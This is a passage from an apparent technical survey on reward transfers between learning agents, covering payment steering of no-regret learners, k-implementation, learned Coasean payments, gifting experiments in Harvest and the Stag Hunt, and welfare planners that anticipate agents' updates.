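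That is the worst case over all no-regret learners, and some learners can be easier to steer. In the Stag Hunt, gradient learners may need payments only until they enter the *basin of attraction* of joint hunting, the set of policies from which they would learn to hunt together without payment.

### What the payer can observe

After a game with several moves, the mediator may have seen only the moves the players made, not what they would have done in situations that never arose. One-shot games don't have this difficulty, because the mediator sees everything the players chose.

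Zhang and colleagues show that if the mediator observes complete strategies, the earlier result carries over, with a constant cap on individual payments and the same rate of $T^{-1/4}$. If it observes only the path of play, no constant cap works for every game.

Their counterexample is a Stag Hunt for $n$ players. Sometimes chance picks one player to choose alone, and that player gets 1/2 for hare and 0 for stag. Otherwise the players choose in turn. The game ends with 0 for everyone as soon as someone chooses hare, and everyone gets 1 if all choose stag. A player cannot tell which case it is in, so it has to use the same strategy in all of them. Suppose that all the players choose hare and the mediator wants one to switch. The mediator could reward that player for choosing stag alone, but this also happens in the target equilibrium, so the payments would never stop. It could instead reward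 the player when it moves first in the group game and chooses stag, and the next player chooses hare. This has a probability of order $1/n^2$, so the payment would have to grow in proportion to $n$.

Steering becomes possible again if the cap can rise with the number of rounds $T$. The mediator pays a small bonus when everyone has followed the target, and a large sum to those who followed it when someone else did not. The largest payment grows as $T^{1/8}$ and the average payment shrinks as $T^{-1/8}$, so halving the average takes 256 times as many rounds. In practice, though, a constant cap of 8 or less was enough to bring a standard no-regret algorithm exactly to the target in most of the benchmark games that Zhang and colleagues tested.

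Harvest and Cleanup have this structure too. A giver sees at most what the others did, not what they would have done elsewhere on the map. LIO's payments also have a fixed upper limit. The negative result concerns this combination of limited observation and capped payments, but it does not rule out steering in any particular game.

Payments alone cannot always steer learners to an equilibrium in which players randomize. The mediator must also be able to recommend actions, which lets it reach a much larger class of equilibria. If it knows the game but not the best equilibrium, it can compute one while steering, at the slower rate of $T^{-1/6}$, provided it sees complete strategies or the game is one-shot.

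*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) drops the assumption that the payer knows the agents' payoffs. The payer infers them from how no-regret agents respond to its payments, which can be expensive. In one construction, the other agents' actions affect their payoffs only while the last agent takes an action it dislikes, so the payer has to give the last agent a payment of 1 in every round to learn the others' payoffs. In the worst case, the total payment needed to learn a game with $n$ agents is at least proportional to the number of rounds needed to learn one with $n-1$.

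### Promises to rational players

The compensation in the steering scheme comes from earlier work on rational players. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004) consider an outside party who can promise payments but cannot change the rules or fine anyone. They assume that the party can observe the players' actions, that the players believe its promises, and that no player uses a *dominated* strategy. A strategy is dominated if another strategy always does at least as well and sometimes does better.

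In their example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent gets 6 if it has the fast one to itself and 4 if it has the slow one to itself. Sharing halves these figures to 3 and 2. The outside party wants the agents to choose different providers, so it promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast one and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast provider is now the better choice for agent 1, and the slow one for agent 2, whatever the other agent does, so they choose different providers and the party pays nothing.

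For any single outcome $z$ of a finite game in which every player has a choice, Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the lowest achievable cost is

$$k(z) = \sum_i \left[\max_{s} U_i(s, z_{-i}) - U_i(z)\right]$$

where $U_i$ is player $i$'s payoff, $s$ is any strategy open to that player, and $z_{-i}$ is what the others do in $z$. Each term is the most that player $i$ could gain by deviating alone. The cost is therefore zero exactly when $z$ is an equilibrium. Finding the cheapest way to secure any one of a set of acceptable outcomes is harder computationally, and they prove that problem NP-hard.

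In the games in this literature, the formula gives meaning to the distinction between greed and fear. Greed is the gain from defecting while the partner cooperates. Fear concerns what happens when the partner defects, so the payer can remove it by promising a payment for that case, which it doesn't have to make when both players cooperate.

| Game | Greed, per player | Cost of securing mutual cooperation, per round |
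|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | none | 0 |
| Chicken (Baumann and colleagues) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (both versions) | 1 | 2 |

In the long run, learners cost at least as much as rational players. A no-regret learner that cooperates with a cooperating partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives up the extra payoff of 1 it would get by defecting in each round. Unless it receives an average of at least 1 per round for cooperating, its regret grows in proportion to $T$, which contradicts the definition of a no-regret learner. Vanishing payments therefore cannot hold no-regret learners at mutual cooperation in that game. They can in the Stag Hunt, but a promise alone may not be enough even there, because the worst-case learners of Zhang and colleagues exhaust any finite budget, whereas Monderer and Tennenholtz's rational players respond to payments they never receive.

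### A learner that pays to prevent harm

*Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) studies a payer that, unlike these two, collects a reward in the game. The paper starts from the Coase theorem in economics, according to which parties who can bargain freely over clearly defined rights will reach an efficient arrangement even if one party's activity harms the other. For example, an upstream firm that pollutes a downstream firm's water would accept payment to produce less. The usual textbook version assumes that both firms know all the payoffs. In the paper, both instead learn by trial and error, as players of a *bandit* problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks from a fixed set of actions and observes only the reward of the action it picked.

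The upstream player's reward depends only on its own action, while the downstream player's depends on both players' actions. Without transfers, a no-regret upstream player settles on an action that maximizes its own reward. If that action is unique and rules out the highest total reward, the loss in total reward grows in proportion to $T$, even if both players' average regret vanishes.

With transfers, the downstream player announces a payment for one upstream action before the upstream player chooses. The lowest payment that makes action $a$ worth choosing is what the upstream player gives up by choosing it:

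$$\tau^*_a = \max_{a'} v^{\text{up}}(a') - v^{\text{up}}(a)$$

where $v^{\text{up}}$ is its expected reward without payments. In the one-sided Escape Room, treated as a single choice between pulling the lever and staying put, this payment is 1. The agent at the door gains 10, pays 1 and keeps 9. Because the payer keeps everything above the lowest sufficient payment, the arrangement that is best for the payer also has the highest total reward.

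The payer does not know $\tau^*_a$ and cannot see the recipient's parameters. Scheid and colleagues' algorithm, BELGIC, finds the payment by a binary search:

1. It offers the midpoint of a range for a long batch of rounds, keeping the offer constant, and counts how often the recipient takes it.
2. If the recipient mostly refuses, the payer searches the upper half of the range. If it mostly accepts, the payer searches the lower half.
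3. After repeating this for every upstream action, the payer adds a small safety margin to each estimate.
4. It then runs an ordinary bandit algorithm to choose both its own action and the upstream action to pay for, subtracting the payment from its reward.

In the Escape Room example, refusals at 0.5 would lead to an offer of 0.75, then 0.875, and so on towards 1. The look-ahead giver gets similar information by differentiating the recipient's update, but BELGIC needs only the recipient's choices and an upper bound on how fast the recipient's regret grows. The batches must be long because a recipient that is still exploring may refuse a good offer or accept a bad one. If the recipient uses a standard bandit algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, the payer's regret is at most of order $T^{3/4}$, up to a logarithmic factor, so its average regret goes to zero.

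The guarantee applies to very long horizons. Scheid and colleagues simulated two firms, each with ten actions, over five million rounds and reported convergence to the social optimum. With the parameter values in their theoretical bound, the search alone could take about 6.3 million rounds at that horizon, so the bound does not explain this result.

BELGIC's payments also work differently from LIO's. The recipient sees the offer before acting and takes it into account at once. The recipient would respond even if its reward estimates were frozen, so the payments are promises and do not count as shaping in the sense used here. The payer also benefits in the same round, which removes the timing problem. During the search, however, BELGIC has to accept poor rounds to learn what to offer later.

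*Online Decision-Making in Tree-Like Multi-Agent Games with Transfers* (2025) extends these transfers to many learners arranged in a tree. Each player pays those directly below it and can receive payments from the player above. The harm still runs in one direction, so no two players try to pay each other.

### When both players can pay

Efficiency is harder to achieve when each player's action affects the other and both can make offers. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, analyse rational players who first announce binding payments that depend on the actions taken, and then play the game. Everyone knows all payoffs, sees all offers and can write contracts at no cost. The outcome can still be inefficient, because each player uses its offers to change the game to its own advantage.

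In one of their examples, two players each choose whether to contribute to a public good, which costs the contributor 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each player, and the second is worth another 3 to each. Both players get 2 if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, that player gets −1 and the other gets 4, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Suppose each player promises the other 2.5 for contributing. Contributing is then best for both, the two payments cancel, and each player gets 2. But player 1 can do better by changing its offer to 2.1 if both contribute and 1.1 if only player 2 does. The table shows the payoffs, with player 1's first.

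| Who contributes | No offers | Both promise 2.5 | Player 1 changes its offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2.4, 1.6 |
| Only player 1 | −1, 4 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Only player 2 | 4, −1 | 1.5, 1.5 | 2.9, 0.1 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Player 2 still does better by contributing, whatever player 1 does. Player 1 now prefers not to contribute and gets 2.9, but the total payoff falls from 4 to 3. Jackson and Wilkie find that public-goods games like this one fall outside the class in which side payments lead to efficiency. Some games with efficient equilibria have only inefficient ones once players can make offers.

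The result depends on which actions the payments can depend on and whether the players make their offers simultaneously or in turn. Player 1's manoeuvre requires an offer whose payment depends on whether player 1 itself contributes. If each payment could depend only on the recipient's action, two offers just above 2 would support mutual contribution, and neither player could gain more than the small margin above 2 by changing its offer. Jackson and Wilkie likewise attribute earlier, more optimistic results to restrictions on the available contracts. In a one-shot game, LIO's incentive function cannot make payments depend on the giver's own action, because its inputs include the other agents' actions but not the giver's. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that when two players make offers in turn, they achieve more of a certain type of efficiency than when they make them simultaneously.

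In *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026), players pay one another while they learn, in games where each player's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from separate two-player games with its neighbours. A player receives payments only if it follows a prescribed strategy. In simulations, these payments raised total reward and sped up convergence for two standard learning algorithms. With 256 players, they added about 5% to the running time. However, the algorithm sets the payments, so the simulations do not test whether a self-interested player would choose to make them.

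In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024), each player is a self-interested user who sets a payment policy for a no-regret agent and leaves the agent to learn its moves. A game is *stable* if no user gains by introducing payments when nobody else pays, provided play continues long enough. The Prisoner's Dilemma with negative payoffs is not stable. Without payments, both agents learn to defect and get −2 per round. If one user's agent pays the other slightly more than 1 for each act of cooperation, the other agent does better by cooperating. The paying agent still defects, gets 0 from the game and pays about 1, so its user ends up with about −1 per round.

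In that calculation, a selfish payer bears the full cost of its payments, and the recipient learns from them. The payer profits because it considers the average over a long run, in which the recipient's early learning hardly counts. It keeps paying forever, since the recipient would otherwise return to defecting. The look-ahead giver in the derivation instead compared a payment's cost with the effect of one update, and learned to stop paying.

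### Commitment, learning and the selfish payer

| Result | Payer | Recipient | Must the recipient trust an offer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Outside the game, knows the game | No-regret learner | No |
| Monderer and Tennenholtz | Outside the game, knows the game | Avoids dominated strategies | Yes |
| Scheid and colleagues | Selfish player that learns | No-regret learner that sees offers | Yes, within each round |
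| Jackson and Wilkie | Selfish players who reason | The same players | Yes |
| *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* | Selfish users who reason | No-regret learner | No |

Commitment matters most when the recipient acts on an offer before receiving anything. A selfish payer would prefer to break its promise once the recipient has acted, so these models assume that it keeps its promise. A recipient that learns from past rewards does not have to trust the payer, and if the payments stop, its behaviour changes only as it learns that they have stopped. The payer therefore does not need to be credible, but it has to make real payments while the recipient learns.

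Only BELGIC is both selfish and a learner, and its guarantee relies on announced offers and a search procedure that its designers supplied. The convergence proof for LIO covers learners on both sides and payments that work through updates, but it omits the cost of paying from the giver's objective. None of these theorems covers a giver that must discover for itself that paying is worthwhile, bears the full cost, and benefits only after the recipient's next updates.

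## Experiments in which giving is one more action

A naive giver first gives because it tries its actions at random. According to the derivation, these gifts should disappear if giving lowers the giver's own reward and the recipient does not react before the episode ends. Experiments can test this prediction and show how the gifts affect learning before they stop.

### Gifts in Harvest

Lupu and Precup gave each of their ten Harvest agents its own deep Q-network, a neural network trained by Q-learning. Agents acted at random with a probability that started at 1 and fell steadily during training. Their gifts did not transfer apples from one agent to another. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) notes that gifts in this research are reward signals, not resources that another agent needs for its task.

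Lupu and Precup compared their three gifting rules with a version without gifts. The rules were zero-sum gifts, a fixed budget of 40 per episode, and a replenishable budget that grew by 1 for every two apples the agent collected.

Perolat and colleagues had already described how groups without gifts develop. At first the agents wander at random and apples stay plentiful. As the agents get better at finding apples, they strip the map and eventually collect less than half as many as they did at first. Their harvest recovers when they tag one another with the beam that removes an agent for 25 steps, because fewer agents are then picking at once.

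Lupu and Precup tracked this collapse using *sustainability*, the average time step at which agents collect their apples, which is low when a group strips the map early. Return is a less reliable measure because it includes gifts, so a gifting budget can raise it even if agents collect no more apples.

All the groups performed similarly for about 1,000 episodes. Performance then collapsed in the groups without gifts and in those with either kind of budget, roughly between episodes 1,500 and 3,500. The zero-sum groups dipped only slightly and reached their best return at around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others. The other groups eventually caught up, so zero-sum gifts affected the course of learning more than the final result. The difference between the curves is large, but each curve averages only four sets of hyper-parameters (the settings of the learning algorithm),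 which is a small sample.

Giving declined towards zero under every rule, so even the group that benefited most from the gifts learned to stop giving them. The recorded rate stayed somewhat higher with budgets, but only because agents that had used up their budget sometimes chose the give-reward action to wait.

### Tagging to avoid a penalty

Lupu and Precup offer two explanations for the zero-sum result. The first is that some of the random actions agents take while exploring are gifts, and each gift lowers the agent's own reward by 1 if anyone is in range. The agent can avoid this loss by first tagging whoever is in front of it, since the tagging beam has the same range as the gift beam.

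By a rough calculation, this incentive could be substantial early in training. Suppose an agent picks at random among ten actions, one of which is to give, so that it gives once every ten steps on average. If it tags the only agent that would otherwise have stayed in range for the next 25 steps, it saves an expected 2.5 in reward, more than the value of two apples. The saving shrinks as the agent explores less.

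Without gifts, agents have no such reason to tag early in training. Perolat and colleagues found that these agents gain nothing from tagging while apples are plentiful and quickly stop. When apples run short, they have to learn how to aim the beam as well as when to use it, whereas zero-sum agents can already aim. Firing rates support this account. While the other groups were collapsing, zero-sum agents mostly fired about a quarter as often as agents without gifts and less than half as often as agents with budgets. Yet they had removed more agents from play earlier in training, so they must have been more accurate.

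This explanation does not depend on the reward that reaches the recipients. The giver learns to remove potential recipients because of its own penalty, which speeds up the group's recovery but is not shaping.

### Did the gifts encourage restraint?

The second explanation is closer to shaping. Lupu and Precup noticed that even when two groups had the same number of agents in play, the zero-sum group could be harvesting more sustainably. They therefore disabled both beams and tested networks saved at intervals during training. Without further training, each agent took the remaining action its network rated highest.

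All the groups eventually became greedy. But networks from zero-sum training that were saved between episodes 1,500 and 3,000 harvested more sustainably than the others, and sometimes left isolated apples alone. The rate of giving in the zero-sum groups levelled off during this period. Lupu and Precup conclude that agents were using gifts to encourage one another to show restraint.

The test shows that the difference does not depend on tagging during the test, but it does not rule out an effect of tagging during training. In Perolat and colleagues' experiments, an agent alone on a map learned to harvest sustainably. So did an agent that was the only one able to tag and kept others out of part of the map by tagging them. Zero-sum agents tagged more effectively early on, so they had fewer active competitors while learning to gather. An agent that left an apple was then more likely to be the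 one that benefited from the regrowth, and could have learned restraint without receiving a gift.

Comparing groups with the same number of agents in play does not settle the question either, because the zero-sum groups reached a given number earlier in training, when all the groups were less skilled at stripping the map.

Together, the experiments' rules for giving only partly test the separate effects of what the giver loses and what the recipient gains.

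| | Giver loses nothing | Giver loses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Recipients gain nothing** | No gifts: collapse | Not tested |
| **Recipients gain reward** | Both budgets: collapse | Zero-sum: no collapse |

Rewarding recipients did not prevent the collapse when givers incurred no penalty. This suggests that the penalty mattered, but the comparison is imperfect because budgets also limited the number of gifts. Lupu and Precup add that a zero-sum giver can tell from its penalty whether anyone was in range, whereas a giver with a budget gets no reward signal from giving. The experiments lacked a condition that subtracted 1 from the giver's reward without passing it on, which would help show whether the penalty alone prevents the collapse or the transfer matters too.

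The early tagging was probably a side effect of the penalty. The restraint could have come from gifts, reduced competition or both. Agents could learn restraint specifically from gifts only if others gave more to those that held back, and nothing in the experiment shows that they did.

Agents also could not reward those that had given to them before, because they could not tell one another apart. Lupu and Precup borrow two conditions for lasting reciprocity from evolutionary biology. There must be many chances to help and some way to identify cheats who accept help without returning it. Harvest meets only the first condition. If agents could recognize one another, a recipient might learn to return gifts within the same episode, and the benefit would then count towards the return that a naive giver maximizes. Without recognition, even a gift that taught restraint would mostly benefit agents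 other than the giver, since any of the ten agents could pick the extra apples.

### A temporary payment with a lasting effect

Wang and colleagues studied zero-sum gifts in the Stag Hunt, where payments would not have to continue once both players had learned to hunt. They proposed that an agent's gift makes hunting less risky for its partner.

Whether two learners end up hunting depends on whether they start in the basin of attraction of joint hunting, the set of policies from which learning leads there. In the version with a penalty of −6 for hunting alone, suppose an agent's partner hunts with probability $q$. Hunting then earns the agent an average of

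$$2q - 6(1-q) = 8q - 6$$

while foraging always earns 1. If both agents start by hunting 90% of the time, hunting earns 1.2, so both learn to hunt more. If they start at 80%, hunting earns only 0.4, and both learn to forage. Without gifts, the first starting point is in the basin of joint hunting and the second is in the basin of joint foraging.

Wang and colleagues then let naive givers choose among four moves: hunt, forage, hunt and give, or forage and give. They computed exact gradients for two agents and followed their learning from many starting points. With gifts, more starting points led to joint hunting at all three penalty levels, and larger gifts had a larger effect.

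### Why the gifts help without any foresight

Lower risk for the recipient cannot explain this result. Both agents move at the same time, so the gift an agent receives does not depend on its own move. If the partner forages and gives 10, hunting earns the recipient 4 instead of −6 and foraging earns 11 instead of 1, so foraging is still better by 7. In the equations of Wang and colleagues, the gift adds the same amount to the payoff of every move the recipient could make, so it drops out of the recipient's gradient.

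The cost to the giver remains, and a calculation from the same equations shows how it can lead the giver itself to hunt. Suppose both agents hunt with probability 0.8 and, independently of that, give 10 with probability 0.25. An agent's policy assigns a score to each move and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient changes each score by the move's probability times the difference between the move's expected reward and the agent's average reward. That average is −1.98, leaving out gifts received, which affect all moves equally.

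| Move | Probability | Expected reward | Difference from average | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 0.60 | 0.4 | +2.38 | +1.43 |
| Forage | 0.15 | 1.0 | +2.98 | +0.45 |
| Hunt and give | 0.20 | −9.6 | −7.62 | −1.52 |
| Forage and give | 0.05 | −9.0 | −7.02 | −0.35 |

Both moves without a gift earn more than the average because the costly gifts lower it. Foraging earns more than hunting, but the agent hunts four times as often as it forages, so the score for hunting rises more. The total probability of hunting also rises, whereas without gifts it would fall from the same starting point. If both agents keep following their gradients, this probability passes 7/8 before they have stopped giving. From then on, hunting earns more than foraging, so its probability would rise even without gifts.

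More generally, let $\gamma$ be the size of the gift, $G$ the total probability of giving, and $\pi_H$ and $\pi_F$ the probabilities of hunting and foraging without giving. The cost of giving adds

$$\gamma\, G\,(\pi_H - \pi_F)$$

to the rate at which the score for hunting gains on the score for foraging. It therefore favours whichever of the two the agent already chooses more often. This can also push an agent towards foraging, but an agent that mostly forages would usually have ended up foraging anyway. The effect can change the outcome for agents that mostly hunt, but not quite often enough for hunting to pay. The formula also fits the finding that larger gifts help more.

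These gradients would be exactly the same if the environment destroyed each gift instead of delivering it, so the transfer contributes nothing. The Harvest experiment did not include this condition. Here, an agent's gifts change its own policy, and its partner learns to hunt because it meets a hunter more often. The gifts do not change the recipient's update, so they do not shape its learning in the sense used here.

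### Gifts between deep Q-learners

Computing the exact gradients requires knowing the expected reward of every move. Wang and colleagues also trained deep Q-networks, which had to estimate these rewards from play. The researchers ran each game 1,024 times from random starting networks, with a gift of 10. The percentages below are the share of runs that reached the equilibrium with the highest total reward.

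| Game | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, −2 for hunting alone | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Stag Hunt, −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Stag Hunt, −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Stag Hunt with three players, −6 | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Stag Hunt with four players, −6 | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Assurance | 56.8% | 63.3% |

Assurance resembles the Stag Hunt, but a player that chooses the better option alone gets 0 instead of a penalty. Wang and colleagues also included two games in which all the equilibria have the same total reward. Agents reached an equilibrium in every run of these two games, with or without gifts.

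Gifts helped most where the penalty for hunting alone was largest, but even there about four in five runs with gifts ended in foraging. The gains were smaller with three or four players, each playing the Stag Hunt with all the others. At the mildest penalty, gifts seemed to do slight harm, though the difference of 3.4 percentage points is a little under two standard errors and could be chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra moves make exploration harder and the partner less predictable, which favours the safe option. They also varied the size of the gift and found that it had to grow with the penalty to help.

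In the two-player Stag Hunt, the success rate with gifts stays between 19% and 22% as the penalty varies, while the rate without gifts ranges from 0% to 25%. The calculation for exact gradients does not carry over directly, since a Q-learner mostly picks the move with the highest estimate instead of adjusting probabilities in proportion. But gifts could have a related effect. A Q-learner updates its estimate for a move only when it makes that move, so a run of gifts first raises the estimate for whatever the recipient is mostly doing. Gifts could therefore keep two agents hunting if both happened to start that way. If each starting network were equally likely to favour hunting or foraging, both agents would start by hunting in a quarter of runs, which is close to the success rates observed with gifts. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

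If it is right, the reward sent changes the recipient's learning by strengthening a habit the recipient already has, but the giver does not choose which habit.

### A gift that depends on what the recipient does

For comparison, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation and Coordination in Heterogeneous Populations with Interaction Diversity*, modelled zero-sum gifts between strong and weak agents. Strong agents can provide a public good alone, while weak agents need a partner's help. When the two meet, the strong agent does best by providing the good and the weak agent by contributing nothing. The model adds a gift from the strong agent to the weak one, but only when both contribute. Strategies with higher payoffs then spread through each population.

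Let $\alpha$ be the weak agent's contribution, $b_s$ the strong agent's benefit and $\eta$ the gift. If strong agents meet only weak ones, cooperation by everyone is stable when

$$\alpha < \eta < b_s - \alpha$$

A gift below this range does not cover the weak agent's contribution. If the gift is above the range, the strong agent does better by withholding both its own contribution and the gift. With $\alpha = 1$ and $b_s = 4$, a gift of 0.5 leaves the weak agents free-riding, a gift of 2 makes everyone cooperate, and a gift of 4 makes cooperation rise and fall in cycles.

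The recipient loses this gift by defecting, so unlike the gifts in Wang and colleagues' work, it changes how cooperating compares with defecting. But the strong agents do not decide whether to give it, because Guo and colleagues set both its size and the condition for receiving it. Their model therefore shows what a useful gift would look like, but not that a naive giver would learn to give it.

### Why naive givers stop

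Wang and colleagues prove that zero-sum gifts create no new pure-strategy equilibria in any one-shot game. Whatever the others do, an agent gets more by making the same move without the gift. So no agent gives anything at a pure-strategy equilibrium, and these equilibria match those of the original game one for one.

The training runs match the proof. In one Stag Hunt run, Wang and colleagues started both agents with high estimates of the value of moves that included gifts. The agents gave often at first, gave less as they learned, and ended up hunting together without gifts. They kept the benefit of coordination because joint hunting is stable by itself.

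The proof does not cover repeated games. Wang and colleagues ran a ten-round Stag Hunt in which each agent saw the other's last action. Agents reached joint hunting in 19.7% of runs with gifts and in none of the runs without them. The researchers describe these results as preliminary and do not report whether giving continued. Some of the gifts may have worked as signals within an episode, so the recipients' updates may not explain the whole result.

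*Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* comes closer to the conditions of the derivation. Its agents are Q-learners that use small simulated quantum circuits in place of ordinary neural networks. They played 50-round games and updated only after each episode. They could see both players' previous moves but not the gifts, so a gift could not serve as a signal. Each gift was worth 1, which was either deducted in full from the giver's reward or drawn from a budget of 10 per episode. Each setting had 15 runs.

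In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the zero-sum agents quickly stopped giving and learned to defect. Agents with a budget gave more often, though their rate of giving fluctuated, and they cooperated for brief periods. This matches the derivation, in which agents learn to give less if gifts reduce their own reward, but no derivative moves giving up or down if gifts don't. But in Chicken and a low-risk Stag Hunt, agents with a budget also gave less over time, which the absence of any loss to the giver does not explain.

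Zero-sum gifts were the only useful kind in Harvest, but in these games they did worse than gifts from a budget. Zero-sum agents did not learn to hunt in the Stag Hunt, whereas agents with a budget partly did. In Chicken, one zero-sum agent ended up exploiting the other, while agents with a budget improved late in training. The learners and games differ in many ways. One difference is that these games have no tagging beam, so a penalty cannot lead agents to learn tagging early. The weak result in the Stag Hunt also fits Wang and colleagues' finding that gifts had no benefit at the mildest penalty.

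The studies therefore do not show a naive giver learning to give because of how its gifts affected what others learned. Random exploration and random starting policies were enough to produce gifts, which could change how a group learned to tag, gather or hunt. But these changes lasted only where the new behaviour was rewarding without the gifts, and the agents learned to stop giving even when the gifts had helped them. Yang and colleagues also tested agents with a give-reward action in Escape Room and Cleanup, as a baseline for their look-ahead givers.

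## Experiments with an outside planner that anticipates updates

A naive giver's learning signal leaves out the benefit of giving reward, and giving also reduces its own reward. An outside planner mostly avoids the second problem, because it collects no reward in the game and its designer can make the penalty for giving as small as they like. The first problem remains, so experiments with planners show how much anticipating the update achieves when giving carries little penalty.

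### The learning rule

The planner of Baumann and colleagues tries to maximize total welfare $V$, the sum of the players' expected extrinsic returns $V_i$. If payments had no limit, a simple scheme would remove the dilemma. The planner could pay each player whatever the others earned, so that everyone's total equals the group's total. Learning a scheme from experience is harder, because payments affect $V$ only through the players' updates.

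The planner gets round this in three steps.

1. It predicts each player's next update. Player $i$ follows the gradient of its extrinsic return plus its expected payments $V_i^p$, so with step size $\eta_i$ its parameters change by $\Delta\theta_i = \eta_i \nabla_i (V_i + V_i^p)$.
2. It estimates welfare after the updates by extending the present slope of welfare in a straight line: $V(\theta + \Delta\theta) \approx V(\theta) + \sum_i \Delta\theta_i^{\top} \nabla_i V(\theta)$.
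3. It differentiates this estimate with respect to its own parameters $\theta_p$, subtracts a cost term, and takes a step of size $\eta_p$.

The result is

$$\Delta\theta_p = \eta_p\left[\sum_i \eta_i \left(\nabla_p \nabla_i V_i^p\right)^{\top} \nabla_i V \;-\; \alpha\, \nabla_p \lVert V^p \rVert_2\right]$$

The sum has the same form as the look-ahead derivative, but uses everyone's welfare instead of one giver's return. In the cost term, $\lVert V^p \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the players' squared expected payments, so a fine counts as much as a bonus of the same size.

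In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma used by Baumann and colleagues, players who cooperate with probabilities $p$ and $q$ receive a total reward of $2 + 2(p+q)$. A player that switches to cooperation loses 1 and gives its partner 3, so the total rises by 2. Under the rule, the planner therefore raises the reward for cooperating relative to defecting for both players, however often they currently cooperate.

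The rule requires each player's parameters and the exact slopes of $V$ and $V^p$. Without the exact slopes, the planner can estimate them from sampled episodes. If it cannot see the parameters either, Baumann and colleagues propose inferring them by finding the values that make the players' observed moves most probable, then using those values in the same formula. They note that players may have reason to hide their inner workings, but they leave experiments with inferred policies to future work.

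### Three games, with and without the planner

In the main experiments, Baumann and colleagues had two players play a one-move game for 4,000 episodes, and repeated each condition ten times. Each player had a single parameter, which set its probability of cooperating, initially 25%. The planner was a one-layer neural network that used exact values and could raise or lower each player's reward by up to 3. The researchers then switched the planner off and let the players continue for another 4,000 episodes.

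| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mutual cooperation** | | | |
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| After switching it off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| **Total extrinsic reward (maximum 6)** | | | |
| No planner | 2.02 | 5.44 | 2.00 |
| With planner | 5.98 | 6.00 | 5.96 |
| After switching it off | 2.60 | 5.73 | 5.99 |

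The planner brought about mutual cooperation in all three games. It nearly tripled total reward in two of them but raised it by only about a tenth in Chicken, even though the rate of mutual cooperation there rose by 95 percentage points. Without a planner, one player in Chicken usually cooperates while the other defects, and their total reward is already 5.5 out of a possible 6.

As in the two-player game, players in a ten-player Prisoner's Dilemma ended up cooperating with one another when the planner was present and defecting when it was absent.

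### When the payments stop

Whether cooperation lasts after the planner is switched off depends on whether mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the unpaid game, as it is in the Stag Hunt. With the payoffs used here, hunting earns more than foraging once the partner hunts more than half the time. The players started out hunting 25% of the time, where unpaid learning leads to foraging. The planner raised this to about 99%, high enough that joint hunting rose slightly even after the payments ended.

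In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator, so unpaid learners drift back to defection. This drift was not quite complete when the experiment stopped. A total reward of 2.60 means that the two players' probabilities of cooperating still summed to 0.30 on average. Mutual cooperation had fallen below half a percent, so in some runs one player must still have been cooperating part of the time.

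The figure for Chicken, 53.8%, varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 29.4 points. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in Chicken either, but defecting against a cooperator gains only 0.5, half as much as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Most likely, many pairs were still moving toward the outcome where one player cooperates and the other defects, in which case 53.8% is not the level at which learning settles.

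The switch-off test distinguishes two ways a planner can influence the players. In the Stag Hunt, temporary rewards were enough to change which outcome the players learned. In the other two games, the planner changed which behavior was most rewarding, and this lasted only while it could still intervene.

### Why the payments shrink

The planner can keep its incentives in place while changing rewards only slightly. To make cooperation the better choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it must add more for cooperating than for defecting, by a gap $d$ greater than 1. It can create this gap with a bonus of $d$ for each act of cooperation or a fine of $d$ for each defection. If players cooperate with probability $p$, the bonus adds $pd$ on average, while the fine subtracts $(1-p)d$. When players cooperate a quarter of the time, the average bonus is a third of the average fine. When they cooperate 99%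 of the time, the average fine is 1/99 of the average bonus.

The planner learned this order by itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it first learned to reward cooperation. Once the players mostly cooperated, it stopped rewarding mutual cooperation and only fined defectors. Since hardly any players defected, the amount it handed out per round fell towards zero.

This is consistent with the earlier result that vanishing payments cannot hold no-regret learners at mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because that result concerns a mediator that cannot fine anyone. Without fines, the temptation to defect stays at 1, and somebody has to match it with a payment in every round. A fine removes the temptation. Baumann and colleagues' planner can therefore maintain cooperation at little cost because it can fine, whereas a giver that can only send positive reward would have to keep paying.

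### Estimated values and pure redistribution

Baumann and colleagues also tested two harder conditions. In one, the planner estimated values from play instead of using the exact ones. In the other, it used the exact values but had to be revenue-neutral, funding bonuses with fines. The table shows mutual cooperation, with the average amount distributed per round in brackets.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
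|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values | 98.7% (0.77) | 99.0% (0.41) | 99.1% (0.45) |
| Exact values, revenue-neutral | 91.4% (0.61) | 98.9% (0.31) | 69.2% (0.19) |
| Estimated values | 61.3% (3.31) | 52.2% (2.65) | 96.0% (4.89) |

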